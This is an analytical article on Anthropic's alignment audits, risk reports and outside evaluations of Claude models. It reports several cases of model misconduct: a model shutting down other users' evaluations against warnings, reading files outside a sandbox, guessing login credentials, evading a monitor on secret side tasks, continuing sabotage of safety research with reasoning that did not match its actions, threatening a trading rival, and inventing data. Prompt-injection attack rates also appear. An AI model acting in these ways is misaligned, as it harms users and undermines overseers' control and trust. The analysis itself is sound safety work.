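| Mythos Preview | Best aligned so far on nearly every measure | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Opus 4.8 | Better than Opus 4.7 on most measures | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 | Very low |
| Opus 5 | Most aligned so far on the audit | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Low |
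| Opus 5.5 | Best audit scores so far | Low |

(Each Fable model is the same model as the Mythos model with that number, but with stricter safeguards.)

The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was large. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives these approximate scores:

| Category (1 is best, 10 is worst) | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.51 | 1.11 |
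| Leaving out important facts | 1.56 | 1.11 |
| Failing to disclose its own bad conduct | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Reckless use of tools | 1.26 | 1.09 |

The lowest possible score is 1, so only the part above 1 reflects misconduct. For sycophancy, that part fell from 0.51 to 0.11, or by almost 80%. Because the score is a mean, the fall could reflect less frequent sycophancy, less severe sycophancy, or both. Mythos Preview's headline score for misaligned behaviour was about 1.4.

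Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most of the audit and cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison, but it ignored explicit constraints slightly more than Mythos 5 and was a little more condescending than the earlier models. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given. By then the audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026).

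### Why the scores do not form a series

Anthropic kept changing the audit during these months. The number of scenarios rose from about 1,150 for Mythos Preview to 1,600 for Opus 5 and 2,100 for Mythos 5.1. Sessions with real software were a major addition in the Mythos Preview audit. For Opus 5, Anthropic added categories such as bypassing a required human approval, and for Mythos 5.1 it added attempts to escape from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). It tested Opus 5.5 with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. One of the two investigator models for Opus 5 was a version of Opus 4.8 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, whereas both investigators for Mythos 5.1 were versions of Mythos 5.

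A score of 1.4 in April would therefore not represent the same conduct as a 1.4 in September. Most of these changes were sensible, because a fixed test misses new problems and models eventually reach the top of its scale. But because of the changes, only comparisons within one system card are reliable.

In another of Anthropic's tests, the results for Opus 5 varied widely with the setup, although the model itself did not change. An automated attacker tried prompt injections against models that were writing code. In July, 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 2.68% in September on the same 40 scenarios. The September test included filters that send some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which handled 57% of the requests that received a valid response. A stronger version of the attacker then succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts.

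The claim that a model is the best so far therefore rests on a chain of comparisons, each with somewhat different scenarios and weights. As with a developer who resets the weights at every release, each model could in principle be judged better than the one before it while the last is no better than the first. This is unlikely when a model improves in nearly every category, as Mythos Preview and Opus 5.5 did, but more plausible when two models have mixed profiles, like Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

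### How the best-behaved model can be the riskiest

*excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's claims that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure", yet "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released. Anthropic also believed the model had no significant coherent goals that conflicted with those it was meant to have.

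In a separate risk report, Anthropic gave two reasons for the higher assessed risk. Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, especially in software engineering and computer security, so it was better at getting around restrictions. People also let it work more independently. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful expert may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients follow the expert up harder mountains.

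*claude mythos preview system card*, a repost of part of the document, describes an incident in which a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation running on a server. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. This mistake required access to the server, and a less capable model might not have been able to make it.

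Later training made such actions rarer. In one test of destructive behaviour, the final Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6. But *Section 4a* adds that when the model did take destructive actions, the consequences were more dramatic.

A simple formula shows how both claims can hold. If N is the number of tasks people give a model, f the share in which it fails, and h the average harm of a failure, the expected harm is

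H = N × f × h.

Suppose a new model fails a fifth as often as the old one, but people give it three times as many tasks, and each failure does four times as much harm.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 5 | 1 |
| Total failures | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 4 units |
| Total harm | 5,000 units | 12,000 units |

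The total number of failures falls by 40%, but the harm rises by a factor of 2.4 (1/5 × 3 × 4). To reduce the harm, the new model's failure rate would have to be less than a twelfth of the old model's.

No average of the behaviour scores could reveal this increase. The audit gives every model about the same number of sessions, so the scores contain no information about N. The judge can mark some failures as worse than others, but only within the simulated situations, whereas h depends on the systems and responsibilities that people give the model. Any rule that combines only the scores must rate two models equally if they score the same in every category, whatever its weights. It would do so even if one model answered questions in a chat window and the other managed a hospital's computers, where a failure could do far more harm.

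The new model in the table is not necessarily worse overall. It causes 4 units of harm per 1,000 tasks, 20% less than the old model's 5. The extra two million tasks presumably benefit the people who requested them. If those people would otherwise have used the old model, with the same harm per failure as before, the three million tasks would have caused 15,000 units of harm instead of 12,000. The developer therefore needs to know where the additional use comes from, as well as how much there is.

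The distinction between conduct and risk also explains an odd result for Opus 5. The public version has filters that pass some risky requests to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, this combined system scored slightly worse in several categories than Opus 5 alone, because the older model is a little more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic still believes the combined system is safer, since the older model's help is less useful to someone who wants to do serious harm. In the formula, f goes up slightly and h goes down by more.

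Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, expects the upward pressure on risk to continue. He argues that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety. The formula supports the logic of his argument, but determining whether alignment techniques or capabilities are improving faster would require estimates of severity and use as well as the audit's failure rates.

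### How Anthropic reaches a risk level

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for the company's risk level through eight main claims rather than calculating it from the audit. It claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that their known misalignment can be expected to do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the ways one could arise. The report supports the claim about hidden misalignment with the results of the alignment assessment, experience from earlier models, and an examination of how Anthropic trained the current ones.

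In an argument of this kind, the weight given to one result can depend on another. For example, if a model were good at acting covertly, its audit scores would be weaker evidence about hidden misalignment, because it might be concealing its misconduct. A weighted mean of a capability score and a conduct score would not capture this dependence.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it had to decide whether the claim about covert abilities still held. On one test of completing a secret side task undetected, the new model did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also replaced the model that monitors its internal use with a stronger one. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 escaped detection in 22% of attempts when it did not reason beforehand and in 13.9% when it did. Mythos Preview had escaped the old monitor in about 15% of attempts in both settings. Anthropic concluded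 that its oversight was not significantly weaker than before, though a cautious reader could take the 22% figure as evidence that it was.

Anthropic raised its assessed risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, not in response to worse audit scores. It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower level, but it was less certain of them than before. The higher level applied to models already in use and stayed in place for Opus 5.5 despite that model's record scores.

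This is a reasonable response to an estimate that has just missed something. A test result can lower the assessed risk only as far as people trust the test, and the incidents gave Anthropic a reason to trust its tests less.

### What the audit did not catch

Outside evaluators discovered those incidents and a milder one involving Fable 5.1. In one of thousands of trials, the model read files outside its sandbox through a weakness in the test environment. The evaluators then searched their records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic considers the case minor because the models altered nothing and did not try to hide what they did.

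An audit of about 4,100 sessions will often miss behaviour this rare. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of sessions.

It also lists gaps that more work could close. The audit has few very long tasks, few tasks where several AI agents work together, and few non-English conversations. The investigator's simulations may also differ from real use, and models can recognise some of them as tests. *Section 4a* reports internal signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of audit transcripts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an account of an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed such signs in that earlier model, and some kinds of misconduct, including cooperation with misuse, became modestly more common.

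Before letting employees use Mythos Preview in its tools for agents, Anthropic gave a team from several departments 24 hours to test the model's alignment. The team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic found the most concerning behaviour only later, by monitoring employees' use of the model.

Comparisons between models also miss faults that all of them share. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some training tasks rewarded the model for guessing login details. It then built a separate test in which models needed a password that nobody had given them. Every Claude model in use tried to obtain or guess login details in every run. A developer who only compared the candidate with the incumbent would have found no difference. Anthropic removed about half of its computer-use tasks from future training runs until it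 could improve them.

Some tests measure something other than what their names suggest, which is a problem of construct validity. In Anthropic's test of "lazy investigation", a model must find out why a computing job is failing, and the right decision in every problem is to leave the system alone. Opus 5 got a perfect score, but so would a model that never acted. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 on this test because it was more hesitant, not more thorough.

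The audit found that Opus 5 misled users about as often as recent models or less often, but reports from people who tried it before its release were less favourable. Both Anthropic's staff and outside users complained of overconfident claims that the model later took back, and sometimes of invented data. Some outside users also said that it did less than they had asked. These reports are not a random sample, and Anthropic notes that some conflict with its measurements, but they come from real work, which the simulated scenarios can only approximate.

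Anthropic had Mythos 5 check a draft of the Opus 5 assessment against the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the draft honest. Its main criticisms were that the draft understated internal measurements of claims Opus 5 made confidently and then retracted, and that it did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when directing other AI agents. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, revised the text, and promised to develop new measures of overconfidence and to analyse work with several agents.

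This kind of review has a weakness, since Mythos 5 was also the judge in the audit and comes from the same family as the model it was assessing. If it fails to notice some kind of misconduct, both the scores and the review will omit it. The problem is less serious for comparisons between Claude models, because a judge that is equally lenient towards all of them still ranks them correctly, though it makes them all look better than they are. But leniency can vary, and Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade transcripts slightly more generously when told that Claude had written them.

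### Tests by other organisations

Outside tests are a partial check because other people choose the scenarios. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether an early version of Opus 5 would sabotage research on AI safety. In one experiment, the institute gave each model a record of work in which sabotage had already begun and measured how often the model actively continued it.

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
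|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 1.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.1% |

The result for Opus 5 supports Anthropic's favourable verdict. The result for Mythos 5 is harder to reconcile with the June system card, which described the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 17 times as often, and its written reasoning did not match its actions in 15.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% for Opus 4.8. The system card and these results can both be accurate, because one narrow kind of misconduct may hardly affect an average over more than a thousand varied scenarios. But sabotage of safety research could do far more harm than most of the misconduct in that average, so the developer should examine it separately.

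The institute warns that its results have substantial limitations. All the models could tell its tests from real use when asked, and the institute examined only one kind of sabotage.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, found another difference that Anthropic's overall verdict did not convey. In a simulation where an early version of Mythos Preview competed against other agents, it found the model "substantially more aggressive" than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off the supplies to dictate prices. The final version may have behaved better. The model also had instructions to pursue a business goal against rivals, and few of the audit's scenarios may have included such instructions. A developer who plans to let a model negotiate or trade would learn more from this test than from the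 model's average over the audit.
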